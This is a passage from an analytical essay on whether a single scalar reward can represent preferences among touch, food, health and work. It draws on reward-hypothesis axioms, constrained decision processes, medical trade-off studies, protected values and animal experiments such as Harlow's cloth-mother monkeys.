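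But the same move can remove any cycle. The modeller can treat "the friend when the alternative is a meal" and "the friend when the alternative is work" as two options. Doing this for all three evenings gives six options, each of which appears in only one comparison, so some set of numbers will fit any pattern of choices. Hayden and Niv warn of this circularity. If the worth of an apple can depend on whatever the person has just seen, eaten or chosen, that worth explains nothing beyond what the recent events already explain.

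A defender can also attribute a cycle to chance. Choices are noisy, since people may repeat their last response, switch for variety or look longer at one option. Someone who likes all three evenings equally and picks at random in each pair has a one in four chance of producing a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Experiments on intransitive choice therefore have to show that a cycle recurs in the same direction while the person's needs stay the same. A defender who never says how much noise to expect can dismiss even a recurring cycle as chance.

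Covering values have the same weakness, because Walasek and Brown can explain any reversal by saying that a different covering value had become relevant. They acknowledge that their view makes everyday decisions harder to study, and suggest using the reasons people give for their choices to identify the covering values behind them. For a fair test, researchers would have to collect these reasons before the choice, because someone who has gone to see her friend can easily say afterwards that company was what mattered.

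## Which preferences a single reward can represent

A modeller who can redescribe the options at will can fit a single number to any choices, so to test the claim that people maximise one reward, we first have to specify what that reward may depend on. For Sutton's reward hypothesis, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which preferences a scalar reward can represent if it depends only on a creature's latest experience (*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*).

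An experience, in their account, combines something the creature perceives with something it does, such as smelling soup and sitting down to eat. A history is a sequence of experiences. The creature's goals are its preferences between histories, and between gambles in which chance decides which history happens. A reward fits these preferences if the preferred option always has the higher expected total, calculated as:

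value of a history = reward of the first experience + γ × value of the rest

The Markov Reward Theorem states that a reward that depends only on the latest experience (a "Markov" reward) can represent a set of preferences exactly when those preferences meet five conditions, or axioms. The discount factor γ may differ from one experience to another. Four of the axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to show when choices between gambles amount to maximising expected utility. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, which concerns time.

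### The five axioms

Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Anna must like a hug more than a sandwich, less than a sandwich, or just as much. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that people's preferences are always complete, and ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast in the same unit. Completeness alone doesn't require a shared unit, though, because a person can rank two things without one. It does rule out options that are on a par in Chang's sense, which means that they can be compared even though neither is better and they aren't equally good.

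Transitivity rules out circles, such as preferring a friend to a meal, a meal to work and work to the friend.

The independence axiom concerns gambles that share an outcome. Suppose Anna prefers a hug to a sandwich. One coin gives her a hug on heads, another gives her a sandwich on heads, and both give her an afternoon off on tails. Independence requires her to prefer the first coin. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) defend the axiom in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, Anna gets the afternoon off whichever coin she chose, and if it shows heads, she is better off with the hug.

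The economist Maurice Allais found a counterexample to independence in 1953. His version used money, but meals can illustrate it. Someone might prefer a good dinner for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a feast, an 89 per cent chance of the good dinner and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same person might prefer a 10 per cent chance of the feast to an 11 per cent chance of the dinner. In both cases they are deciding whether to swap an 11 per cent chance of the dinner for a 10 per cent chance of the feast. The other 89 per cent is the dinner in the first case and nothing in the second, and under independence that difference shouldn't affect the choice.

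Bowling and colleagues reply that people's goals are distinct from their behaviour, so someone who chooses like this may be pursuing a rational goal badly. This defends Sutton's hypothesis as a claim about goals, but it is less useful for describing the choices people actually make between hugs and food.

Continuity requires that if Anna prefers a dinner to a sandwich and a sandwich to going hungry, some gamble between the dinner and going hungry is exactly as good to her as the sandwich.

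Temporal indifference is the axiom about time. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Anna spends the evening with friends or cleaning the oven, and a ten-minute bus ride will come before one of these. If she doesn't discount the future, the axiom requires her not to care which evening the ride comes before. If she does discount it, the ride may shrink the difference in value between the two evenings by the discount factor γ, but it can't reverse which one she prefers. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a similar axiom, memorylessness, under which a person can ignore the past when comparing possible futures.

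Anna may prefer a meal to a hug before lunch and a hug to a meal afterwards, which seems to violate temporal indifference. The axiom can hold only if her experience includes how hungry she is, so that eating when hungry and eating when full count as different experiences.

Abel and colleagues point out that writing down a reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and they advise checking whether that suits the goal in question. They do not conclude that researchers should abandon the reward hypothesis.

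### From the axioms to a reward

The proof starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, which imply that each history has a utility. The utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. Bowling and colleagues set the utility of an empty history, in which nothing happens, to 0, and define the reward of an experience as the utility of a history that contains only that experience.

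Now compare a history that starts with a bus ride and continues with an evening out with one that contains only the bus ride. Temporal indifference requires the difference between them to be γ times the difference between the evening out and nothing:

utility(ride, then evening) - utility(ride) = γ × (utility(evening) - 0)

The utility of the ride is its reward, so:

utility(ride, then evening) = reward(ride) + γ × utility(evening)

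Splitting the evening into its own experiences in the same way produces the discounted total that defines value.

If temporal indifference is the only condition that fails, a scalar reward still exists, equal to the rise in utility from adding the latest experience to all earlier ones. But this reward can depend on the creature's entire past, so a creature with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

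The theorem doesn't restrict how touch, food and work contribute to the reward of an experience. The reward could be a weighted sum, for example, or a sum with an extra term for meals in company. Anna's preferences could therefore satisfy all five axioms and still break the conditions for adding rewards, so evidence against a weighted sum isn't by itself evidence against a single reward.

### An option that no linear sum will pick

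Vamplew and colleagues object that adding up objectives with fixed weights prevents a creature from choosing certain options, however it sets the weights. Suppose Anna can spend a day in one of three ways:

| Day | Touch | Food | Equal weights of 0.5 | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With family | 10 | 0 | 5 | 3.16 |
| With a friend | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| At a food festival | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3.16 |

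If she wants some of each good, she may well prefer the day with her friend, but no linear sum can make that day the best. If the weights add up to 1, the day with her friend always scores 4. At least one weight must be 0.5 or more, so one of the other days always scores at least 5.

The square roots solve the problem because they give a moderate amount of both goods a higher total than a large amount of one. The saturating curve S, used earlier to divide an afternoon between hugs and food, gives the same result, with 1.96 for the friend and 1.00 for each of the other days. The objection therefore applies to linear sums, not to the LessWrong formula.

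The best choice also depends on whether the curve applies to each day's amounts or to totals over several days. Suppose Anna has two free days and can either see her friend twice or spend one day with family and one at the festival. If she takes the square roots separately for each day, seeing her friend twice scores 8 and the mixed plan scores 6.32. If she takes the square roots of the two-day totals, the mixed plan still scores √10 + √10 = 6.32, but seeing her friend twice scores √8 + √8 = 5.66. Someone who cares about her total over a week may therefore do better with one-sided days than with balanced ones.

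### Bringing the past into the present

Applying the curve to a running total makes each day's reward depend on the days before it. The first day with family raises the square root of Anna's total touch from 0 to 3.16. A second, identical day raises it only to 4.47, so its reward is 1.31. A reward that depends only on what she does today can't represent this difference.

Some goals have the same problem even without saturation. Suppose Anna wants to spend either her lunch hour or her evening with friends and the other on work, and doesn't mind which. If the reward for each hour ignores what she did in the other, her possible plans have these totals:

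| Lunch hour | Evening | Does she want this plan? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | Work | yes | a + d |
| Work | Friends | yes | b + c |
| Friends | Friends | no | a + c |
| Work | Work | no | b + d |

The two plans she wants have a combined reward of a + b + c + d, and so do the two she doesn't want. The plans she wants therefore can't both score higher than both of the others, whatever the four rewards are. Bowling and colleagues trace a problem with the same structure to a violation of temporal indifference.

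The solution is to include a record of the past in the creature's present state. If Anna remembers at dinner time what she did at lunch, seeing friends can have a reward of 1 if she worked and 0 if she has already seen them. Abel and Ho mention stock-augmented decision-making, a recent reinforcement learning method in which the system's state includes a running total, called the stock. This method can represent goals such as keeping a total within a certain range.

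Such records can make learning harder because they multiply the situations a single learner has to deal with. The body helps by summarising the past. For example, someone who feels hungry doesn't need to remember every meal. Finished tasks may need a more detailed record, since a person has to know which tasks they have done as well as how many.

If the record contains everything that has happened, a reward can fit any preferences that meet the other four axioms, so the claim predicts much less.

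### Lexical priority

A better memory won't let a single reward represent preferences that break continuity. Suppose Anna gives health lexical priority over food, so that no amount of food can make up for any loss of health, and food matters only when health is equal. She then prefers good health with a feast to good health with a plain meal, and prefers both to slightly worse health with a feast.

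Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes to be exactly as good as the plain meal, but no such gamble exists. Anna prefers the plain meal to any gamble that includes a chance of worse health. Without that chance, she is certain to get good health with a feast, which she prefers to the plain meal.

If any improvement in health outranks any improvement in food, and both vary smoothly, then no assignment of numbers to outcomes can match this preference, even without gambles. Debreu showed this in 1954, and Vamplew and colleagues use the result to argue against scalar reward. At each level of health, a feast needs a higher number than a plain meal, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels of health can't overlap, because a plain meal in better health needs a higher number than a feast in worse health. Each gap contains at least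 one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of health, but a smooth scale has more levels than there are fractions.

Several numbers can represent some preferences that a single number can't. For example, Anna could compare two options by their health scores first and look at their food scores only if the health scores are equal. Bowling and colleagues note that in 1953 the mathematician Melvin Hausner extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to utilities with several dimensions by dropping the continuity axiom.

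A large enough weight on health gives it strict priority over food when outcomes are certain, but not when they involve risk. If food never adds more than 10 points and health comes in whole steps, a weight of 11 per step ranks all certain outcomes in the right order. With that weight, a 1 per cent chance of losing a step of health lowers the expected reward by only 0.11 points, so one extra point of food more than makes up for it. Raising the weight to 1,100 prevents that trade, but two points of food would still make up for a 0.1 per cent chance of losing a step.

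Strict priority may be less workable in practice than a large weight. Almost everything people do, including going out to buy food, slightly changes their chance of illness or injury. Someone who gave health strict priority would hardly ever find two options equally good for her health, so food would almost never affect her choices.

### A limit on risk

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026) argue that living creatures have goals that no scalar reward can represent. They accept that having several drives, or weights that change with context, is not enough to show this. Their case rests on the limits beyond which a body dies, which they argue make a drive more like a minimum standard to meet than a quantity to maximise. For example, an animal may gather food while keeping the risk to its survival within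 a limit.

Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible but must keep its average chance of meeting a fox at or below 1 per cent a day:

| Plan | Food | Chance of meeting a fox |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | 10 | 2% |
| Meadow | 4 | 1% |
| Burrow | 0 | 0% |
| Coin toss between forest and burrow | 5 | 1% |
| Coin toss between meadow and burrow | 2 | 0.5% |

The animal prefers the meadow to the forest because the forest exceeds the limit. If a coin toss decides whether it leaves the burrow, it prefers the forest instead, because both gambles are within the limit and the one with the forest offers more food. This violates independence, under which adding the same chance of staying in the burrow to both options should not change the preference.

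The best plan in the table is to toss a coin to choose between the forest and the burrow. A scalar reward can't make this the only best plan. The value of the coin toss is the average of the values of the forest and the burrow, so it can't be higher than both.

Subtracting a penalty for danger does not guarantee that the animal stays within the permitted risk. If each percentage point of risk subtracts 5 points, the forest scores 10 - 10 = 0, the meadow scores -1 and the burrow scores 0. The animal is then indifferent between the forest and the burrow, so going to the forest every day scores the same as tossing a coin to choose between them, even though it carries twice the permitted risk. With a slightly lower penalty the animal always goes to the forest, and with a slightly higher one it never leaves the burrow. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows that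 this problem is general. Even the ideal penalty leaves ties, and some of the tied plans break the limit.

A steep penalty works better if the animal remembers its recent risks. Suppose it loses 100 points for going out at all on the day after a visit to the forest. It will then alternate between the forest and the burrow, averaging 5 units of food and a 1 per cent risk per day without tossing a coin. If the forest's food doubles to 20 units, it will still alternate, whereas an animal that loses 5 points per percentage point of risk would go to the forest every day.

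The copy is imperfect because enough food can outweigh the penalty, while a true limit holds however much food is on offer. If the forest offered 300 units of food, going there daily would bring 200 points a day after the penalty, compared with an average of 150 for alternating, so the animal would break the limit. The record is also useless for a choice the animal makes only once, because there is no second day to balance the first.

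Another option is to let the penalty change over time. Szepesvári describes learning methods that raise it while the system is over the limit and lower it otherwise. The system can settle on the right mixture if the penalty adjusts quickly compared with behaviour, but it swings between the extremes if the penalty adjusts slowly. At each moment there is a single reward, but its weights keep changing, much as they do in the thermostat model. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a fixed reward can't express a class of goals that includes limits like this one. These goals depend on how a creature divides its time between situations. For example, if someone wants to spend equal time on friends, cooking and work, the worth of an hour's cooking depends on how she spends her other hours.

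Bowling and colleagues question whether such limits are coherent goals. Suppose the coin toss sends the animal to the forest. At the edge of the trees, it faces a 2 per cent risk, which is over the limit, so it should turn back. The plan was acceptable only because the coin might have landed the other way, and that possibility no longer reduces the animal's risk. The objection is strong for a single trip but weaker for a limit on average risk over many days, because the animal then does spend some of those days safe in the burrow.

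Hamidi and Deacon also need to show that animals have such limits. A lethal body temperature is a limit on a bodily state, and a large negative reward for reaching it can represent that limit without breaking any axiom. Independence fails only if the animal also caps its chance of dying, no matter what it could gain by taking more risk. They cite evidence from dopamine neurons, signals from inside the body and simulated agents for keeping objectives separate, but none of it tests for such a cap. They also argue that completeness fails in evolution because nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers, but a single animal choosing between food and company never has to make that comparison.

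To test whether an animal has a fixed cap on risk, researchers could change how much food a dangerous place offers. If the food doubles, an animal that weighs food against danger should take more risk, while one already at its cap should take the same risk and eat more.

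## What the refusal to accept cancer for hugs shows

The LessWrong commenter's argument about cancer and hugs has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People accept some harms to get other goods, as when cooks risk cutting a finger for a better meal.
2. Nobody would accept cancer to get more hugs, presumably not even to go from none to one.
3. If rewards and pains were completely independent, the prospect of illness could not affect anyone's pursuit of hugs, and the prospect of a good meal could not affect anyone's willingness to risk a cut.
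4. Some biological mechanism must therefore integrate expected rewards and pains into decisions.

The conclusion follows if "integrate" means only that different rewards and harms affect the same decision. A weighted sum also requires people to have an exchange rate between health and touch, and the refusal does not show that they have one.

### Refusing, accepting and naming a price

Suppose Anna would accept a hug on its own and avoid cancer on its own. Someone now offers her hugs and cancer together. She might refuse no matter how many hugs she is offered, accept no matter how severe the cancer is, or accept only if there are enough hugs to outweigh the cancer.

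If she always refuses, concern for her health has stopped her from taking hugs she would otherwise take. If she always accepts, her wish for hugs has made her accept an illness she would otherwise avoid. If she refuses 40 hugs but accepts 50, her decision depends on both the illness and the number of hugs. Health and touch affect the same decision in every case, so the commenter's conclusion would hold even if people accepted cancer in exchange for hugs.

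We can infer an exchange rate between health and hugs only if a person's answer changes with the number of hugs offered. If Anna accepts a certain illness for 50 hugs but not for 40, avoiding the illness is worth between 40 and 50 hugs to her. If she refuses every offer, she may put a very large weight on health, or she may give it lexical priority over hugs. She may also have a veto, a process that blocks any action whose harm passes some threshold, whatever its benefits. The hormone that stops a sea slug from eating its own eggs works much like a veto.

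The claim that people trade different goods against one another therefore rests on the cooking example. That example is not decisive, because a cook who ignored every risk below a certain level would also chop onions. A cook who uses a sharp slicer when guests are coming, but not when she is eating alone, would be better evidence, because she takes the same risk only when the meal matters more.

### What the formula predicts about cancer

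Without weights, and with the same saturating curve as before, the LessWrong formula lets hugs add at most 1 to the reward and pain subtract at most 1. Suppose cancer brings 5 units of pain, which subtract 0.993. One hug adds 0.63, so Anna refuses cancer for a single hug, but six hugs add 0.998, so she accepts it for six. However many hugs she gets, her net reward stays below 0.007. The formula therefore predicts that she will be nearly indifferent between a healthy life without hugs and cancer with plenty of them, although its author expected a firm refusal.

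A larger weight solves this problem. If cancer has a weight of 20 and its term is at the ceiling, it subtracts 20 points, and no number of hugs makes up for it. Small risks are another matter. A 1-in-1,000 chance of cancer lowers the expected reward by only 0.02, so Anna takes that risk for her first hug. She is indifferent when the risk times 20 equals what the hug adds:

| Offer | Adds | Risk of cancer at which Anna is indifferent |
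|---|---|---|
| First hug | 0.63 | 3.2% |
| Second hug | 0.23 | 1.2% |
| Third hug | 0.09 | 0.4% |
| Unlimited hugs, starting from none | 1.00 | 5.0% |

If every hug carried a separate 1-in-1,000 risk, she would take four and decline the fifth, which adds only about 0.01.

Someone can consistently refuse cancer for any number of hugs but accept a small risk of it for one hug only if the total value of hugs saturates at some maximum. If every hug added 0.63, however many she had already had, 32 hugs would outweigh certain cancer. Baron and Leshner (2000) argue in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that someone who accepts a small chance of a loss in return for a benefit should also accept a large chance if the benefit is big enough, unless the utility of the benefit has a maximum.

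If Anna gives health lexical priority, which breaks the continuity axiom, she will turn down the 1-in-1,000 risk too. Asking about small risks is therefore more useful than asking about a certainty of cancer for finding out whether people give health strict priority or just a large weight.

Another way to repair the formula is to count the later hugs, meals and finished tasks that cancer takes away. Suppose Anna has 40 years left, and a year has a reward of 2 without hugs and 2.63 with a hug every day. Without discounting, her remaining life has a value of 80 if nobody hugs her. If daily hugs came with an illness that shortened her life by 20 years, her total would be 20 × 2.63 = 52.6, so she would refuse. If the illness took five years and did no other harm, her total would be 35 × 2.63 = 92, so she would accept. She would give up at most about 9.6 years for daily hugs.

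This version can explain why nobody would accept cancer for a single hug without giving cancer a special weight in the model. However, it also predicts that a person without any touch would give up several years of life for daily hugs. The commenter's premise is about one hug, which is easy to refuse, and "cancer" includes both fatal tumours and skin cancers that a doctor can remove in an afternoon. It is much less obvious that nobody would accept a curable skin cancer for a lifetime of affection.

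### Giving up survival for speech or sex

Some cancer patients have to make a similar choice. Around 1980, about 60 per cent of people with one type of advanced cancer of the larynx were alive three years after an operation that cost them their normal speech. Radiation left speech normal or nearly normal, but only 30 to 40 per cent survived for three years. In *Speech and survival*, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) interviewed 37 healthy volunteers, 12 firefighters and 25 managers, and used expected utility theory to work out which treatment best fitted each person's attitudes. They concluded that about 20 per cent would choose radiation to keep their speech, even though it lowered their chance of surviving three years by 20 to 30 percentage points.

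Wise, Fried and colleagues objected in a letter that none of the volunteers had the disease. People who do have it may well care more about survival. But *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life* also reports that 20 per cent of patients would accept a shorter life to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life. Their doctors and other carers overestimated this, with 46 per cent thinking their patients would make the trade. The patients' answers have a different weakness, because people who have had the operation and adapted to it may find losing their speech less terrible than people who still face it.

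Singer, Tasch and colleagues (1991), in *Sex or survival*, put a similar choice to 50 men aged 45 to 70 who were not known to have prostate cancer. Interviewers asked the men to imagine that 90 per cent of patients survived for five years after surgery, and that 90 per cent became impotent after surgery but only 40 per cent after radiotherapy. They then found out how much lower survival with radiotherapy could be before each man preferred surgery. While 32 per cent of the men would not give up any chance of survival, 68 per cent would give up 10 percentage points or more. The median was 10 points, and one extreme answer was 80.

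These answers imply an exchange rate. For the median man, a 50-point lower risk of impotence made up for a 10-point lower chance of surviving five years, so he valued his potency about a fifth as much as five-year survival. However, men who were more interested in sex, or had it more often, were not significantly more willing to make the trade. Only education made a clear difference. A sample of 50 could easily miss a modest effect, but the answers may also partly reflect how the men dealt with hypothetical percentages. According to ecancer's *Men with prostate cancer willing to accept lower survival odds*, men in a later British study who actually had the disease were also willing, on average, to accept slightly lower survival if the risk of side effects was low.

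All these people were choosing how to treat a cancer, whereas the commenter imagined a healthy person accepting one. Their choices still show that many people will accept a greater chance of dying from cancer for something other than survival. Speech and sex are also closer to hugs than most medical outcomes are, since people value both partly for the contact with other people.

### People who will not give up any time

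Health economists ask people about trades like these to measure how bad different illnesses are. In a time trade-off, someone might choose between ten years with an illness and a shorter life in full health. The interviewer shortens the healthy life until the person finds the two equally good. If that happens at eight years, the illness has a score of 0.8. In a standard gamble, the person chooses between living with the illness and taking a treatment that will either cure or kill them, and the interviewer varies the odds.

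The share of people who refuse any trade varies widely between studies. In *Self-esteem in patients with venous thromboembolism predicts time trade-off values*, 46 of 128 people who had had blood clots would not give up any time for better health. In *Social preferences for health states associated with acute myeloid leukemia*, another British study, only 5 of 125 participants refused when they considered life with leukaemia.

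The severity of the illness explains some of this variation. In *Acute and chronic impact of cardiovascular events on health state utilities*, 87 per cent of 200 participants would give up some time to avoid the lasting effects of a stroke, but only 51 per cent would do so to avoid those of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. At least 36 per cent must have been willing to trade time to avoid the stroke's effects but not the heart condition's. If they had given length of life strict priority, they would have refused both trades. A large weight on length of life explains their answers better, because avoiding a milder illness may not be worth even the smallest amount of time on offer.

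A survey on mental health, *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals and members of the general public attribute to different health states?*, contains all three patterns that Anna might show. Of about 120 participants, five refused every trade, and seven always gave up as many years as they could. Of all the answers, 12 per cent were refusals, 26 per cent gave up the maximum, and most fell in between. Refusals again varied with the condition. Five per cent of participants refused to give up any time to avoid psychosis, while 20 per cent refused to give up any to avoid the side effects of medication.

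A refusal can also depend on how the researcher asks. *Construct validity of the interview Time Trade-Off and computer Time Trade-Off* describes 30 people with rheumatoid arthritis who answered once in an interview and once on a computer. Ten refused to give up any time when interviewed and eight when using the computer, but only six refused both times. Half of the twelve people who refused therefore did so only once, which would be odd if every refusal expressed an absolute priority. Many time trade-offs also use steps of months or years, so someone who would give up only a week counts as refusing.

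Family duties may also matter. *Impact of caregiver and parenting status on time trade-off and standard gamble* reports that only 23 per cent of 30 caregivers would give up some of their lifespan to avoid one illness, compared with 46 per cent of 50 non-caregivers. The difference went the same way for almost all the illnesses but was statistically significant for only some. Caregivers may refuse because other people would also lose something if the caregiver died sooner. If so, refusing to give up life can result from weighing several goods, including other people's need for company and care.

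### Contact and the risk of infection

During the COVID-19 pandemic, hugs carried a risk of serious illness. In the interviews in *When, why, and how do People Deviate from Physical Distancing Measures During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, many people said they had broken the rules to see those they loved. One woman kept visiting her 90-year-old mother because her mother's well-being mattered more to her than her own. Some found that messages and video calls did not meet their need for contact. *Prioritizing Protecting Oneself Over the COVID-19 Virus Versus Other Health and Social Needs* describes older people living alone who were prepared to risk infection for a visit, but whose families stayed away to protect them. These interviews show that some people accepted a risk to their health for company, but not how common such choices were.

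Surveys have measured such trade-offs, although most asked about public restrictions rather than hugs. In a nationwide American study, *Willingness to Accept Trade Offs Among COVID 19 Cases Social Distancing Restrictions and Economic Impact*, 36 per cent of people were reluctant to accept any increase in the risk of infection. Another 25 per cent would accept a risk of up to 16 per cent if the economy recovered in two years instead of three. A smaller group would accept a risk of more than 20 per cent to end social distancing in May rather than July or October. For *Public Preferences for Social Distancing Policy Measures*, Eshun-Wilson, Mody and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,428 people in Missouri. Most would tolerate a ban on large gatherings and the closure of social venues, though distinct groups accepted different trade-offs.

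The risk people will accept for touch may also depend on how long they have gone without it. *Social touch deprivation during COVID-19* reports that people's ratings of how much they wanted intimate touch were about 6 points higher for every 30 extra days in lockdown, while their wish for friendly touch hardly changed. People who had spent longer in lockdown may also have differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the need grows. If the need does grow, a person who refuses a risky hug in the first week may accept it in the tenth. A model with fixed weights for touch and risk would not describe both choices, although a thermostat model could.

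We can also infer exchange rates from what people would pay. Suppose Anna would pay £50, but not £500, for sun cream that lowers her chance of skin cancer by 1 in 10,000. At that rate, avoiding a skin cancer she was otherwise certain to get is worth between £500,000 and £5 million to her. She may not have that much, so the rate for small risks need not hold for large ones. In *A behavioral economic risk aversion experiment in the context of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Kluwe-Schiavon, Viola and colleagues (2021) asked 8,345 people in Brazil how high the risk of infection would have to be before they stayed at home and lost their salary. On average, they would tolerate a risk of 38 per cent.

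*Trade-offs during the COVID-19 pandemic*, based on 2,191 responses in Portugal, measures several goods on one scale. On average, people would give up 30 per cent of their income instead of 10 per cent to avoid about 47 deaths a day. They would accept a strict lockdown instead of mild restrictions to avoid about 24 deaths a day. By this measure, losing the extra income was about twice as bad as living under the stricter rules. But researchers usually calculate such exchange rates by fitting a weighted sum to people's choices, so the rates alone are not evidence that people use one.

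Exchange rates based on behaviour can also be wrong because people misjudge the risk. ESRI's *Public underweighted risk of COVID transmission when meeting others indoors* (2022) describes an experiment from the summer of 2020 that compared the public's estimates with those of medical experts. People gave too little weight to whether a meeting was indoors. If Anna thinks a visit has a 1 per cent risk when the true risk is 3 per cent, an observer who uses the true figure will conclude that she values the visit three times as much as she does.

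### Whether a stated refusal holds

Some people refuse a trade because they think it would be wrong whatever they were offered in return. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) call a value protected if it resists trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones. They propose that protected values come from rules about what a person may do, rather than from consequences alone. For example, someone may refuse to buy shares in a company that destroys forests even if the purchase would not affect any forest.

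As Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues note, people with a protected value seem to act as if that value had infinite utility, and it is unclear whether infinite utility makes sense. Giving health infinite utility, like giving it strict priority, would stop Anna from taking even the tiny risk of crossing a road to meet a friend.

Baron and Leshner tested how firmly people hold such values. In one experiment, 49 people imagined that they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The wheat had benefits such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, but it might also cause harm, such as killing one in every million people who ate it. In some cases, people said that the wheat would be unacceptable if it did any harm at all. Yet they often approved it in those same cases when the harm was unlikely. These are the approval rates when the benefit was certain:

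| Chance of the harm | Cases where people had ruled out any harm | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

Under lexical priority, every figure in the middle column would be zero. Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held", but many refusals held even at the lowest risk, where people withheld approval in more than half of the protected cases. Those who gave way may have treated a chance of 1 in 10 million as no chance at all, as Baron and Leshner acknowledge. They would then be applying a threshold rather than making a trade. The steady fall from 43 to 10 per cent fits a trade better, although people with different thresholds could produce the same averages.

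Reflection also weakens some refusals. In another of their experiments, people tried to think of benefits that would justify actions they had ruled out, such as causing the extinction of a species. The share of actions they ruled out fell from 48 to 34 per cent, while it stayed about the same for actions they had not reconsidered. When people thought of an exception, they often sacrificed some of a good to save more of it, such as one species to save several others. These exceptions don't require an exchange rate between different goods.

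The refusal to accept cancer for hugs probably doesn't reflect a protected value. Baron and Leshner mostly asked about forests, child labour, discrimination and other public or moral issues, not about people's own health. Anna can refuse because the harm of cancer far outweighs the benefit of the hugs. If she were following a rule against trading away her health, she should be just as unwilling to risk a cold for them.

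*Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* describes earlier research by Beattie in which people might say they could not compare a higher risk of cancer with a lower risk of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, but their judgements were often consistent and reliable. This is some evidence against Walasek and Brown's view that people have no general scale, but it is limited because both harms concern health and could fall under one covering value.

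The wording of the offer also matters. *Protected values and omission bias* (1999) reports that some people will sacrifice such values more readily to prevent a loss than to make a gain. The commenter asked about gaining hugs, whereas the patients with cancer of the larynx stood to lose their speech. A grandmother who would refuse any risk for one more hug a week might accept a considerable risk to keep the hugs she has.

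### Rats that starved

Some animals come close to accepting any harm to their health for a reward. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, let hungry rats press one bar for food and another for electrical stimulation of the brain. Food was available only for a short period each day. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of that time pressing for stimulation that they starved, while those with electrodes in the septal area, where stimulation is also rewarding, did not.

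The rats that starved may have traded food for stimulation because they valued stimulation more. If so, they must have valued it more even as they grew weaker. That is surprising on the thermostat model, in which the reward of a meal rises steeply with hunger.

Research on monkeys may explain why the rats starved. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, found that stimulation at some rewarding sites activated neurons that also responded to the sight or taste of food, but only when the monkeys were hungry. Monkeys worked less for stimulation near these neurons once they were full. If the rats' electrodes had a similar effect, hunger would have made both food and stimulation more rewarding. Stimulation doesn't reduce hunger as eating does, so it would have stayed rewarding. The rats could have compared the two rewards correctly and still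 starved, because stimulation would have acted on the brain like food without nourishing them.

Alternatively, the stimulation may have taken over the rats' behaviour without their comparing it with food. To find out, researchers could weaken the current or increase the amount of food per press. Rats that compare the two should switch to food at some point, and sooner when they get more of it, but if the current controls their behaviour, they should keep pressing for stimulation however much food they could have. Other rats have traded stimulation against sugar water, so rats can make such comparisons.

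A rat could compare each pulse of current with each pellet without weighing either against starving days later. Anna has to look ahead to refuse, because the hug comes at once and the cancer may not make her ill for years. If her decision depended only on immediate rewards, she would take the hug. So whatever mechanism integrates her rewards and pains must include harms she only expects, which she may know about only because someone told her.

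## Whether choices between different rewards are consistent

Behaviour alone can show that touch, food and finished tasks share one scale only if people or animals trade one for another at measurable rates, and those rates are consistent from one choice to the next.

### Contact and milk

In the 1950s, most psychologists thought that infants came to love their mothers because mothers brought food and relieved pain. On this view, a hug is rewarding only as a means to milk. In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) tested this idea on eight newborn rhesus monkeys. Each had access to two dummy mothers, one covered in soft cloth and one made of bare wire mesh. Four monkeys got milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire mother.

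Throughout 165 days of testing, both groups spent far more time on the cloth mother. The infants that fed from the wire mother spent less time on her as they grew older, although the theory predicted a growing attachment. Harlow's *Love in Infant Monkeys* describes four other monkeys that had no mother of any kind for their first eight months. Within days of meeting the cloth and wire mothers, they began settling into a routine of eight to ten hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour on the wire one. Monkeys that had grown up with the cloth mother spent nearly twice as long on her as these four did.

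Contact is therefore rewarding in itself, but the hours spent on each mother don't show how it compares with milk, because the infants never had to give up one for the other. A monkey that has drunk its fill gains nothing by staying on the wire mother, so it would spend the rest of the day on the cloth mother even if it valued milk far more. To measure how much milk an infant would give up for contact, researchers would have to slow the flow of milk until the infant had to choose between drinking enough and clinging.

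Harlow saw contact compete with play. In a strange room, infant monkeys used the cloth mother as a base, leaving her to examine a toy and then returning. After he separated them from her at about five and a half months, they clung to her during three-minute reunions and rarely left to play. Harlow concluded that deprivation had strengthened the need for contact until it overwhelmed curiosity. This fits the thermostat model, in which weights change, better than a model with a fixed weight.

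*The social versus food preference test* (Reppucci and Veenema, 2020) describes a test in which rats and mice choose between another animal at one end of a box and food at the other. Hunger makes them spend more of their time near the food. Time is again only a rough measure of how much an animal values each reward. A better measure would be how many times it will press a lever for a minute of company compared with a pellet of food.

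### Putting a price on a smile

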